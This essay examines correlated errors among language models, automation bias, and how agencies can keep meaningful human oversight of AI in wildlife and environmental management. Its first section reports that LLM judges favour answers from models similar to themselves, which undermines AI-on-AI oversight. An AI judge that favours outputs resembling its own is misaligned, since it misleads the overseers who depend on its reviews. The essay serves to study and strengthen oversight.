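An agency that consults language models from different companies may not get independent opinions, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

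Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' fitted formula estimates that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

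These comparisons probably overstate how much the models' origins matter. Some wrong answers seem more plausible than others, to people as well as models, so even independent models would agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. If the official answer is wrong, the best models will tend to agree on the right one, and the test will count this as a shared mistake. This could explain part of why more accurate models appear to share more mistakes.

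Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. It is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions rather than 1%. In this simple case, the similarity equals ρ in the earlier formula. With more than two options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and also accounts for each model's confidence.

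The researchers then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers corrected for the judged models' accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%). Kim, Garg and colleagues attribute this to judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Choosing a review agent from another company therefore only partly solves the problem of self-preference.

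Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In an earlier test, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer. In a recent study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question also tended to agree, choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. None of these studies covers ecological work, where a model may have to read a table or interpret a survey, so they show only that the independence of models' errors needs testing before anyone relies on it.

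### Competing models of the mallard

In 1995 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service began using competing models to set duck hunting rules, an approach called adaptive harvest management. The models are conventional population models, not AI, but the programme meets the two most important needs of an ensemble, because predictions are made in advance and then compared with a survey that none of the models produced.

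For more than twenty years, the Service used four models for the mallards that breed in the middle of the continent, combining two views of hunting with two views of breeding. Hunting deaths could be additive, leaving the remaining ducks' chances of survival unchanged, or compensatory, meaning that fewer of the remaining ducks die from other causes, which makes up for some of the loss. Breeding could be strongly or weakly density-dependent, meaning that crowding reduces the number of young per adult by a lot or a little. A long hunting season does least harm if deaths are compensatory and breeding recovers strongly when numbers fall. If neither is true, the same season could deplete the population.

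The yearly cycle works as follows:

1. The Service takes the latest figures for mallards and for the ponds they breed near, along with a weight for each model that expresses how much confidence it deserves.
2. It calculates which of a few packages of rules, from liberal to closed, should give the largest total harvest over the long term. This requires keeping the population viable.
3. Each model predicts the next breeding population under the chosen rules.
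4. When the survey results arrive, the Service raises the weights of the models that predicted well and lowers the others.

The fourth step applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's old weight by the probability that the model gave to the observed count, then rescaling the weights to add up to 100%. For example, two models with equal weights might predict 7.0 million and 7.6 million mallards, each with a standard error of 0.6 million. If the survey finds 7.2 million, the weights become 54% and 46%. One year changes the weights only slightly, but ten such years in a row would raise the first model's weight to 84%.

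The four real models started with equal weights in 1995, so each side of each question had 50%. By 2005, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005*, weakly density-dependent breeding had 91% and additive deaths had 58%, which the Service called "equivocal". By 2019, the latest year for which the four models' weights are available, weakly density-dependent breeding had over 99% and additive deaths had 72%. Within the limits of these models, the programme has nearly settled how crowding affects breeding, but after 24 years the weights only moderately favoured the view that hunting adds to deaths.

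One probable reason is that the rules have varied little. The reports for the 2022, 2024 and 2025 seasons all recommend the liberal package throughout the country, in each case after another liberal season. When hunting pressure hardly changes, it is hard to separate its effect from that of drought. The Service would learn more if some seasons were restrictive, but hunters would have fewer days to hunt.

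The survey has also exposed errors that all the models shared. From 1998 to 1999 the population grew more than any of the four had predicted, perhaps because all of them lacked some important factor. The weights can't reveal a shared error, because they always total 100%. In the two-model example, a count of 9.0 million would raise the second model's weight from 50% to 94%, although its prediction was 1.4 million too low. The Service also revised the models extensively in 2002, partly because their estimates of survival and breeding had apparently been too high. Shifting weight among models that all had this bias would not have removed it. The Service warns that a model can predict numbers well for reasons that have little to do with the biology it assumes.

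The pandemic showed how much the programme depends on the survey. With no full survey in 2020 or 2021, the Service couldn't update the weights and had to use predictions in place of counts. Its 2021 prediction of 8.62 million mallards had a standard error of 1.43 million. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) gives a standard error of 0.25 million for the 2024 count of 6.61 million.

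By the time of the report for the 2024 season, the Service had replaced the four models with a single one that estimates from the data how strongly hunting affects survival and crowding affects breeding. This makes sense if the truth lies between the old extremes. The new model still expresses uncertainty through a range of values, but they all share one structure, as the 500 models of each microcosm did. If that structure is wrong, the Service no longer has a model with a different structure to compare it with.

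This is a difficult period for the new model, because the Service's latest mallard estimate is the lowest in 33 years (Split Reed, *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low*, 2026). According to Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, the harvest models still indicate that current hunting is sustainable, and biologists attribute the decline mainly to drought and habitat loss. They may well be right, but hunting rules have been nearly constant for years, which makes that harder to confirm from the counts alone.

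### Acting when models disagree

Averaging the predictions in an ensemble can hide its most useful information, which is how the models disagree. Suppose an invasive weed is spreading through a wetland, and an agency could release an insect that eats it. Model A predicts that the insect will eat only the weed. Model B predicts that it will also attack native plants. The agency could instead remove some of the weed by hand, or test the insect in a greenhouse for a year before deciding. The table shows how each option would change the native vegetation.

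| Action | If model A is right | If model B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Release the insect now | 400 hectares gained | 600 hectares lost |
| Remove the weed by hand | 100 gained | 100 gained |
| Test for a year, then choose | 360 gained | 60 gained |

If the agency gives model A a weight of 70%, releasing the insect immediately gains 100 hectares on average. Neither model predicts a result close to that, and the average makes the release look as good as hand removal. Testing first gains 270 hectares on average, because the agency then releases the insect only if it is safe. Immediate release is the better choice only if the agency is more than 94% confident in model A.

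The disagreement is therefore a reason for the agency to delay a step it can't undo and to collect data on the point in dispute, which here is whether the insect eats native plants. More photographs of the weed would not help. The calculation assumes that the greenhouse test gives a clear answer and that the agency loses only 40 hectares by waiting. If it would lose more than 210 hectares in a year's delay, hand removal would be better than testing. Waiting can also do irreversible harm when a species is close to extinction.

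If no test is possible, the agency can choose hand removal, the action with an acceptable result under every model. Fisheries scientists use the same principle when they test a catch rule on several simulated stocks. If model A is right, choosing hand removal gives up 300 hectares. The choice also depends heavily on the most pessimistic model, so an agency needs a standard for deciding which models to include, such as their record on past predictions.

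Disagreement between models can also show which questions experts should review. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. If experts had correctly answered every question on which the models disagreed, errors could have remained only where all 15 gave the same wrong answer, at most 1.6% of the questions. But with 15 models, at least one might differ from the rest on a large share of the questions, which would leave the experts with many to answer.

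All these uses depend on the models disagreeing. If both wetland models relied on the same feeding trial, and that trial had left out the native plants, both would predict that the release was safe, and the agency would see no reason to test.

### When one good model may be enough

Averaging a good model with a weaker one can give a less accurate result than using the good model alone. Suppose one population model is typically off by 100 animals and another, independent of it, by 200. Their simple average is typically off by 112. Giving the better model 80% of the weight reduces the error to 89, so the weaker model still helps if the agency knows roughly how large each model's error is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the 15-model vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, though giving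 the weaker models equal votes probably contributed.

Evidence from ecology is similar. Species-distribution models predict where a species can live from records of where people have found it, and ecologists often combine several models into an ensemble. *Testing whether ensemble modelling is advantageous* (Hao, Elith and colleagues, 2020) compared ensembles with single models for Australian eucalypts. The ensembles predicted well, but not consistently better than their component models or one carefully tuned model. For the four species where the researchers could test predictions at different latitudes, the tuned model did better. The models in an ensemble usually learn from the same records, so if collectors mostly worked near roads, every model has that bias.

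An ensemble can still be useful when nobody knows which model is best. Researchers used an answer key to identify the best model for Colombian law, but an agency working in a new forest wouldn't have one. Averaging the models' outputs protects the agency from accidentally relying on the worst model. This advantage shrinks once the agency has enough independent field data to rank its models, because it can then weight them by their past accuracy or keep only the best.

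Somebody also has to update, test and understand every extra model. With a correlation of 0.6, going from nine models to ten adds only about a hundredth of an independent model, which would rarely justify the expense. Surveys cost money too. The Wisconsin Waterfowl Association claims that the Fish and Wildlife Service is withdrawing from adaptive harvest management for lack of resources, leaving states to pay for their own research. This is one group's account, and the Service did publish a report for the 2026 season. In August 2026 it also finalised a simpler rule, which replaces yearly federal rulemaking with a hunting memorandum every three years but keeps yearly decisions on harvest levels. *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026) states that the Service will continue to evaluate biological data. Less paperwork need not weaken the programme,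 but cutting the survey would, because the Service would have no independent count against which to judge its models.

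## What rigorous human oversight would require

Officials choose the hunting season, using the mallard models only as advice. In most environmental work, a person also makes the final decision to cull, spray or close a fishery. This protects an ecosystem only if that person would notice a bad recommendation and could stop it. Experiments suggest that people often miss bad recommendations, especially when spotting the mistake takes specialist knowledge.

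### Why a person's approval is not enough

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept automated suggestions without checking them enough. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) measured it using camera-trap photographs from the Serengeti. They asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. An AI model had been unsure about all 80, and its best guess was right for half of them. Participants saw each photograph with the model's guess, a note that the model had deferred to them, both, or neither.

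When participants saw only the model's guess and it was wrong, they answered correctly 41.9% of the time. In the other conditions, they were right about the same kind of photograph 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. A wrong guess lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points compared with no message, while a right one raised it by only 5.1. Participants did best, at 61.9% overall, when they knew that the model was unsure but couldn't see its guess.

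People also tended to misclassify the same photographs as the model. When they couldn't see its guess, they correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs it had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Human review was therefore less accurate on the photographs where the agency would most need it. These images were unusually hard, and the participants weren't specialists. Bondi and colleagues expect the pattern to vary with the task and the reviewers' expertise.

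Experts are less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but they still often do. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had invented but attributed to a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Because the researchers chose how many suggestions would be wrong (12 of the last 40), the experiment doesn't measure how often a real product gives bad advice.

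How often people catch mistakes also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. The nitrogen mistake, in which an agent misread "as nitrate", belongs to this last group. All the participants saw suggested figures, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have done without them.

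A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, mainly because they missed fewer errors. When participants had to supply the right figure for every error they reported, they reported fewer errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures and their overall accuracy didn't fall. An agency that mainly wants to avoid missed errors should therefore make it as easy to reject a recommendation as to approve it.

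Reviewers may also learn the model's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. An ecologist who has spent years confirming a classifier's labels may therefore be a less independent judge than her field experience suggests. Many reviewers have less field experience than she does, as the South African horizon scan warned.

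The volume of work adds to the problem. If a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day, one reviewer working eight hours has 29 seconds for each. Sending only uncertain cases to people saves a lot of time. Bondi and colleagues estimate that it could cut review of a month's photographs from 302 hours to about three. The 302 hours are based on ten seconds per photograph, but the researchers also say that easy ones take about one second. At that speed, reviewing every photograph would take roughly 30 hours.

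More human review does not always improve results, although people are not always worse than machines. *Man versus machine* compared ways to sort camera-trap images and found that the AI was faster, cheaper and more accurate than the human reviewers. The researchers attribute the reviewers' mistakes to causes such as fatigue, boredom and rushing. A tired person who looks at every image may add little beyond formal approval.

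### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green made a broader case against relying on human sign-off. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing them. The blame for a failure may then fall on that person instead of on whoever chose the system.

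Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that its form of oversight works, before using one. The public could then review the plan and reject it. For a trap network, the agency would have to test whether rangers notice mistaken kills before relying on them to do so.

Later writers have mostly tried to repair oversight rather than abandon it. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have poor incentives, and proposes safeguards such as limited terms and collective decisions. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. These proposals make Green's standard more practical,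 but his demand for evidence still stands, because an overseer can meet all four conditions on paper and still approve a wrong label.

Hausmann, Toivonen and Cortés-Capano (2026) reach a similar position from environmental politics in *A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability*. They want the people affected to be able to reject, restrict or withdraw AI, which a committee that can only adjust a system's settings can't do.

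### Working requirements

The table lists what an agency would need in practice and the failure that each item helps to prevent.

| Requirement | Failure it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Independent field data | The reviewer checks a model's output against more of the same model's output |
| Knowledge of the ecosystem | An impossible record looks normal to the reviewer |
| Authority and time to stop an action | The reviewer sees the problem, but the cull goes ahead |
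| Limits and stop rules fixed in advance | Staff explain away each warning because the work has already begun |
| Records of which model produced which data | A software update looks like a change in the wildlife |
| Random audits as well as review of flagged cases | Confident errors never reach a person |
| A named person responsible for the whole chain | Each team checks its own step, and nobody follows the effect on the animals |

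The first three depend on one another. Holko (2026), in *Toward relational biosecurity*, cites work showing that oversight is effective only when people both understand the context and have the authority to act. She is writing about biotechnology, but the point also applies to environmental management. A botanist who recognises a protected plant in a spraying plan can't save it if only the contractor can stop the drone, and a director who can stop the drone may not recognise the plant.

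Holko adds that perhaps nobody can see everything in a complex system, which is the difficulty with the last row. In the Tanzanian elephant example, every team could work carefully and they could still produce a misleading trend. The named person therefore needs access to the records of every linked system, and must be responsible for asking what else is changing the same landscape.

The limits have to be set first because people judge a result more kindly once they have invested in it. Ammar and colleagues recommend setting performance thresholds in advance, ideally with the people who will use the output, and documenting each model's version and configuration. For devices that process data in the field, they recommend minimum logs and a record of which data the device discards.

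Such records are useful even for a single sighting. In *Image recognition in iRecord*, Skinner and Hutchinson describe work on adding image recognition to iRecord, a British wildlife recording system. One of their concerns is that verifiers should be able to see how recorders have used AI. If a verifier knows that an observer simply accepted the app's suggestion, she can count the observer and the app as one opinion.

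### What a random audit can find

Suppose that 0.1% of an agency's records are wrong and an expert checks 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 0.63

or 63%. There is therefore a 37% chance of a clean sample even though the database contains errors. Three such samples raise the chance of including at least one error to 95%.

These figures assume that the expert recognises every error. If she caught only 31%, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with the hardest type, the chance of finding a problem in a sample of 1,000 would fall to about 27%. The agency can estimate her catch rate by planting known errors in the sample. It can't infer the rate from how often she is right, because at an error rate of 0.1%, someone who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time.

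The auditor should give her own answer before seeing the model's. Researchers don't always arrange this. In *Structured Habitat Attribute Extraction from Camera-Trap Images Using a Vision–Language Model*, five researchers separately judged 102 images with the model's output on screen, so their agreement with the model and with one another is weaker evidence than five blind judgements would be. *Applying deep learning to right whale photo identification* warns that a high confidence score could make reviewers favour the first match they see even more strongly, and it urges managers of whale catalogues to keep verifying matches independently.

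The sample also has to include cases where the model reported nothing. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* used a classifier for the eastern whip-poor-will that had 100% precision and 35% recall in a test. An expert who reviewed only its detections would have found no mistakes, although the classifier missed 65% of the clips that contained the bird. That may do little harm in a survey with 16 visits per site, but it would be a serious weakness in an alarm that had to respond to a single call.

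Rare species need to be sampled separately because a random sample can easily miss them. If 50 of 100,000 records are labelled as a rare frog, a random sample of 1,000 will probably include none of them. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, tested the language model GPT-5.2 on 10,000 photographs of Colombian vertebrates. For species with little photographic data, the predicted accuracy was only 6–12% in most groups and 41% in mammals. Newer models may do better, but average accuracy over all records would still be a poor measure of accuracy for the frog. Checking every record labelled as the frog would find false reports of it. To find frogs the model has mislabelled, the expert also has to sample records labelled as similar species.

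### The British Bat Survey

The British Bat Survey combines several of these safeguards. Volunteers put out sound recorders, and an algorithm called BatDetect2 identifies the species from images of the sound. Ecologists then review uncertain identifications, especially those of rare or hard-to-identify species. The survey also retrains the software and estimates national population trends, which inform conservation policy.

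Ammar and colleagues present the survey as a model of responsible practice, and much supports that view. The developers have published and tested the algorithm. The survey sets its thresholds to detect as many bats as possible, then relies on experts to remove the false detections. New recordings become available for testing each year, and annual reports explain changes in method. The detections are used for population indicators, not enforcement, so a wrong label doesn't directly trigger action against anyone. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations involved in British wildlife monitoring, including the trust that runs the survey, so an outside evaluation would still be useful.

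Experts mainly see the calls that the software is uncertain about, so they may never see a rare bat's call that it confidently assigns to a common species. In a test on about 150,000 photographs, Bondi and colleagues' system would have sent 1,297 to people. The model was right about 57.7% of those and 97.8% of the rest, so people would have had a chance to correct roughly 550 errors but would never have seen another 3,300, or about six in every seven errors. The bat survey probably sends experts a larger share of its data, in which case fewer errors would escape review, but confident ones could still go unchecked.

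Confident errors can also distort a trend. Suppose the recorders pick up 1,000 calls of a rare bat each year. The software confidently assigns 600 to a common relative, and experts correctly identify the other 400. The count is too low, but the trend is right as long as these proportions stay the same. Then an update reduces the confident errors to 400. The survey now records 600 calls of the rare bat, an apparent increase of 50%, although there are no more bats than before. Experts never saw the 600 misnamed calls, so their corrections couldn't have helped the earlier version avoid those errors.

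A random audit should find this easily. If 60,000 confident calls are labelled as the common bat and 600 of those labels are wrong, a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten errors. The survey could also run each new version on old recordings before publishing a trend. That requires keeping the audio, which the survey stores selectively to reduce costs. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a random portion of the recordings it would normally delete. Some bats sound so alike that experts can't always tell them apart by ear either, and for those species the survey would need evidence from captured bats or known roosts.

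### Rangers who run the system

People who work on the land can supply both field data and local knowledge. In the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area in northern Australia, rangers use camera traps to follow animals that matter to their culture and to conservation. After consulting the community about safeguards, they introduced MegaDetector, a model that finds images containing animals. According to Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026), the model cut the images to analyse from 925,088 to 172,290 and the processing time from six months to two. Rangers could then concentrate on identifying species, and they used some of the saved time for language documentation and workshops.

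This division of work keeps the harder judgement with people who know the animals. Cara Penton, an ecologist who works with the rangers, calls the result "strong data" because people helped collect, verify and process it. The account comes from the organisations involved and mostly measures time saved. A blind check of a few thousand of the 752,798 images the model set aside would show roughly how many animals it missed.

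*AI-centered conservation efforts can only be ethical if Indigenous people help lead* (2026), a Mongabay commentary, argues that Indigenous communities should decide whether and how their ecological knowledge enters an AI system. It also recommends that developers design tools with communities rather than for them, and gives the example of a sea ice forecasting service led by Alaska Natives. This is partly a claim about rights, which would hold even if community control did nothing for accuracy. Control also has a practical use, because a community can withdraw its data from a system that is doing harm.

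The Felixer, a supposedly autonomous device that sprays feral cats with poison, takes a lot of skill to operate. Rangers run it for months in camera-only mode before arming it, and they adapt it to the site. Reardon-Smith watched a ranger in a Queensland rainforest level the ground with a shovel. The ranger had also fitted a bigger solar panel and battery because the light was dim, and laid artificial grass under the unit to keep mud off the sensors. A supervisor in a distant office would see a blurred image but might not know that rain had caused it.

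Reardon-Smith also reports that practitioners often put action ahead of research because native species are close to extinction. This is understandable, but it may leave the person who knows the device best with little time to measure its effects. An agency that pays for training and checking as part of the job is less likely to have a machine that nobody properly oversees.

### Matching oversight to speed and reversibility

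No agency can check every output with equal care, so how much it checks before an action should depend on how quickly the system has to act and whether anyone can undo the result.

A person should approve each action that is irreversible and can wait. Examples include releasing a new insect and dropping poison over a forest. Killing an animal caught in a cage trap also qualifies, because the trap holds the animal while a ranger looks at the photograph. As in an audit, the approver should judge the original evidence before seeing the AI's recommendation.

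A kill trap has a second or less to act, so people can't approve each kill. They have to approve the limits instead, such as the place, season, target species, software version and maximum number of kills. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) describes COTSbot, an underwater robot built to find and kill the starfish that eat coral on the Great Barrier Reef. It carries 200 lethal injections, which limits the damage a faulty classifier could do on one dive. If a fast action is easy to reverse, such as alerting a train driver to slow down for elephants, the system can act first and staff can review it later.

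Monitoring usually needs only periodic audits. The strongest case for light review comes from studies in which AI and expert labels led to similar conclusions. The Applied Ecologist's summary of work by Thornton and colleagues argues that full automation would help large programmes reach decisions sooner. That is reasonable for a distribution map of common mammals. But if a manager later connects the map to a rule that starts a cull whenever deer exceed a set number, the same labels help determine when deer are killed and need stricter checks.

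### One trap network, from trial to suspension

The invented forest with 100 smart traps can show how these rules would work together. With a classifier that detects half of the rats and mistakes a weka for a rat on 1% of visits, the forest ends up with about 500 rats and 300 weka, and the traps kill about 1,000 rats and 15 weka a year.

The agency first runs the traps in recording-only mode. An ecologist identifies the animals without seeing the classifier's labels, and the trial continues until it covers enough visits by different birds, including young ones. The agency also counts rats and weka by a method that doesn't use the traps. A named manager then signs the limits. If the weka population can bear 15 deaths a year, she might decide to suspend the network if it kills five in any month. For a more threatened bird, she might stop at the first death.

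Once the traps are live, they fire without human approval, but a person looks at a photograph of every kill. With about 1,000 kills a year, that is only about 20 photographs a week. Staff also check a random sample of visits when the trap did not fire.

The stop rule has to distinguish a real change from chance. At 15 deaths a year, the average is 1.25 a month. If deaths are independent, the chance of five or more in a month is about 0.9%, so the rule would cause a false alarm roughly once in ten years. If the rats vanished, the traps would stay open and deaths would rise to about 75 a year, or 6.25 a month. The rule would then have a 75% chance of stopping the network within a month and 94% within two. A yearly count of weka would reveal the change far more slowly.

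When the limit is reached, the ranger on duty disarms all the traps without asking permission. Restarting them requires both the named manager and someone from outside the trapping team, who must first establish the cause. If the classifier hasn't changed but the traps are open more often, removing most of the traps or raising them out of the birds' reach may be better than retraining the classifier. Any software update also returns the network to recording-only mode, even if the new version detects more rats, because raising detection from 50% to 60% doomed the weka in this forest.

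Suspension can harm the weka by letting rats recover. With 500 rats, predation kills about 27 of the 300 weka a year, and with 1,000 it would kill 54. Stopping the network at every doubtful photograph could therefore kill more birds than it saves. The agency needs a deadline for the investigation and another way to control rats in the meantime, such as cage traps that a person checks.

### What European law requires

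The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

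This covers several of the requirements above, but most wildlife work probably falls outside it. The Act's list of high-risk uses has no entry for conservation or wildlife control. It includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which could cover software that monitors pressure in a water network. A system that sets priorities for sending out firefighters could count as high-risk when used in a wildfire. In law enforcement, the list covers some tools that assess an individual's risk of offending, so a program that rated named poaching suspects might qualify, while a map of grid squares where poaching is likely probably would not. AI safety components in certain regulated products can also be high-risk, but that category concerns harm to people or property. A trap that endangers only weka would be hard to fit into any of these groups.

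The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also doesn't govern a trap that an agency uses only in New Zealand or Australia.

Even where the Act applies, its minimum period for keeping logs may be too short for ecology. Organisations generally have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but the weka in the forest described above don't start to decline until about six years after the change that causes the decline. An agency would need to keep its logs for years to find out what went wrong.

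### The case for more autonomous management

Some ecologists and designers want less human control. Climate change and invasive species reach every landscape, so keeping a place wild now takes constant human work, which makes it less wild. *Designing Autonomy* (2017), by Bradley Cantrell, Laura Martin and Erle Ellis, asks whether a deep-learning system could look after such a place without people directing each step. Real Life's *Decision Trees* describes such a system using drones to plant seeds that adjust the nitrogen in the soil and robots to shift the course of a river as the sea rises. The system might also discover methods that no ecologist has thought of, just as game-playing programs have found new strategies in Go.

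Political delay can do more damage than a machine's mistakes, and a sensor network can respond at night or in a remote valley when nobody is there. A system that people rarely interrupt might also allow natural changes, such as a shifting river, that a manager under public pressure would reverse.

The essay in Real Life raises a problem that better technology wouldn't solve. Go has a clear winner, but people haven't agreed on what success means for an ecosystem. Somebody has to choose the system's goal, and its programmers could end up deciding which species live. Removing people from daily management moves their influence into the design, where the public has less chance to see it, and also removes the rangers who might have noticed that the goal was wrong.

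Chapman and colleagues examine this shift of power in reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Their example is a program that sets fishing quotas. Its designers might represent the sea only by the size of one fish stock, or also include the species that eat that fish. They might let the program choose only a yearly catch, or also let it close areas for part of the season. Each of these choices, which a private company may make, rules out some policies before the software has learned anything. Chapman and colleagues note that such systems were mostly proposals when the paper appeared.

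If the stock then collapses, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. The developer could argue that the program had changed as it interacted with the environment, so outside events caused the bad quotas. The agency could say that it had followed the best available tool. Chapman and colleagues recommend involving affected communities in defining the problem, keeping the code and training process open, auditing the system, and working with environmental lawyers to determine who is responsible for what.

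Their proposals don't rule out autonomy. An agency could test Cantrell's idea in a small fenced wetland where staff could undo most of the results. Written limits would make responsibility clearer there too. If the agency and the developer had agreed beforehand that the system must stop when a certain number of nests fail, neither could easily claim later that nobody had foreseen the loss.
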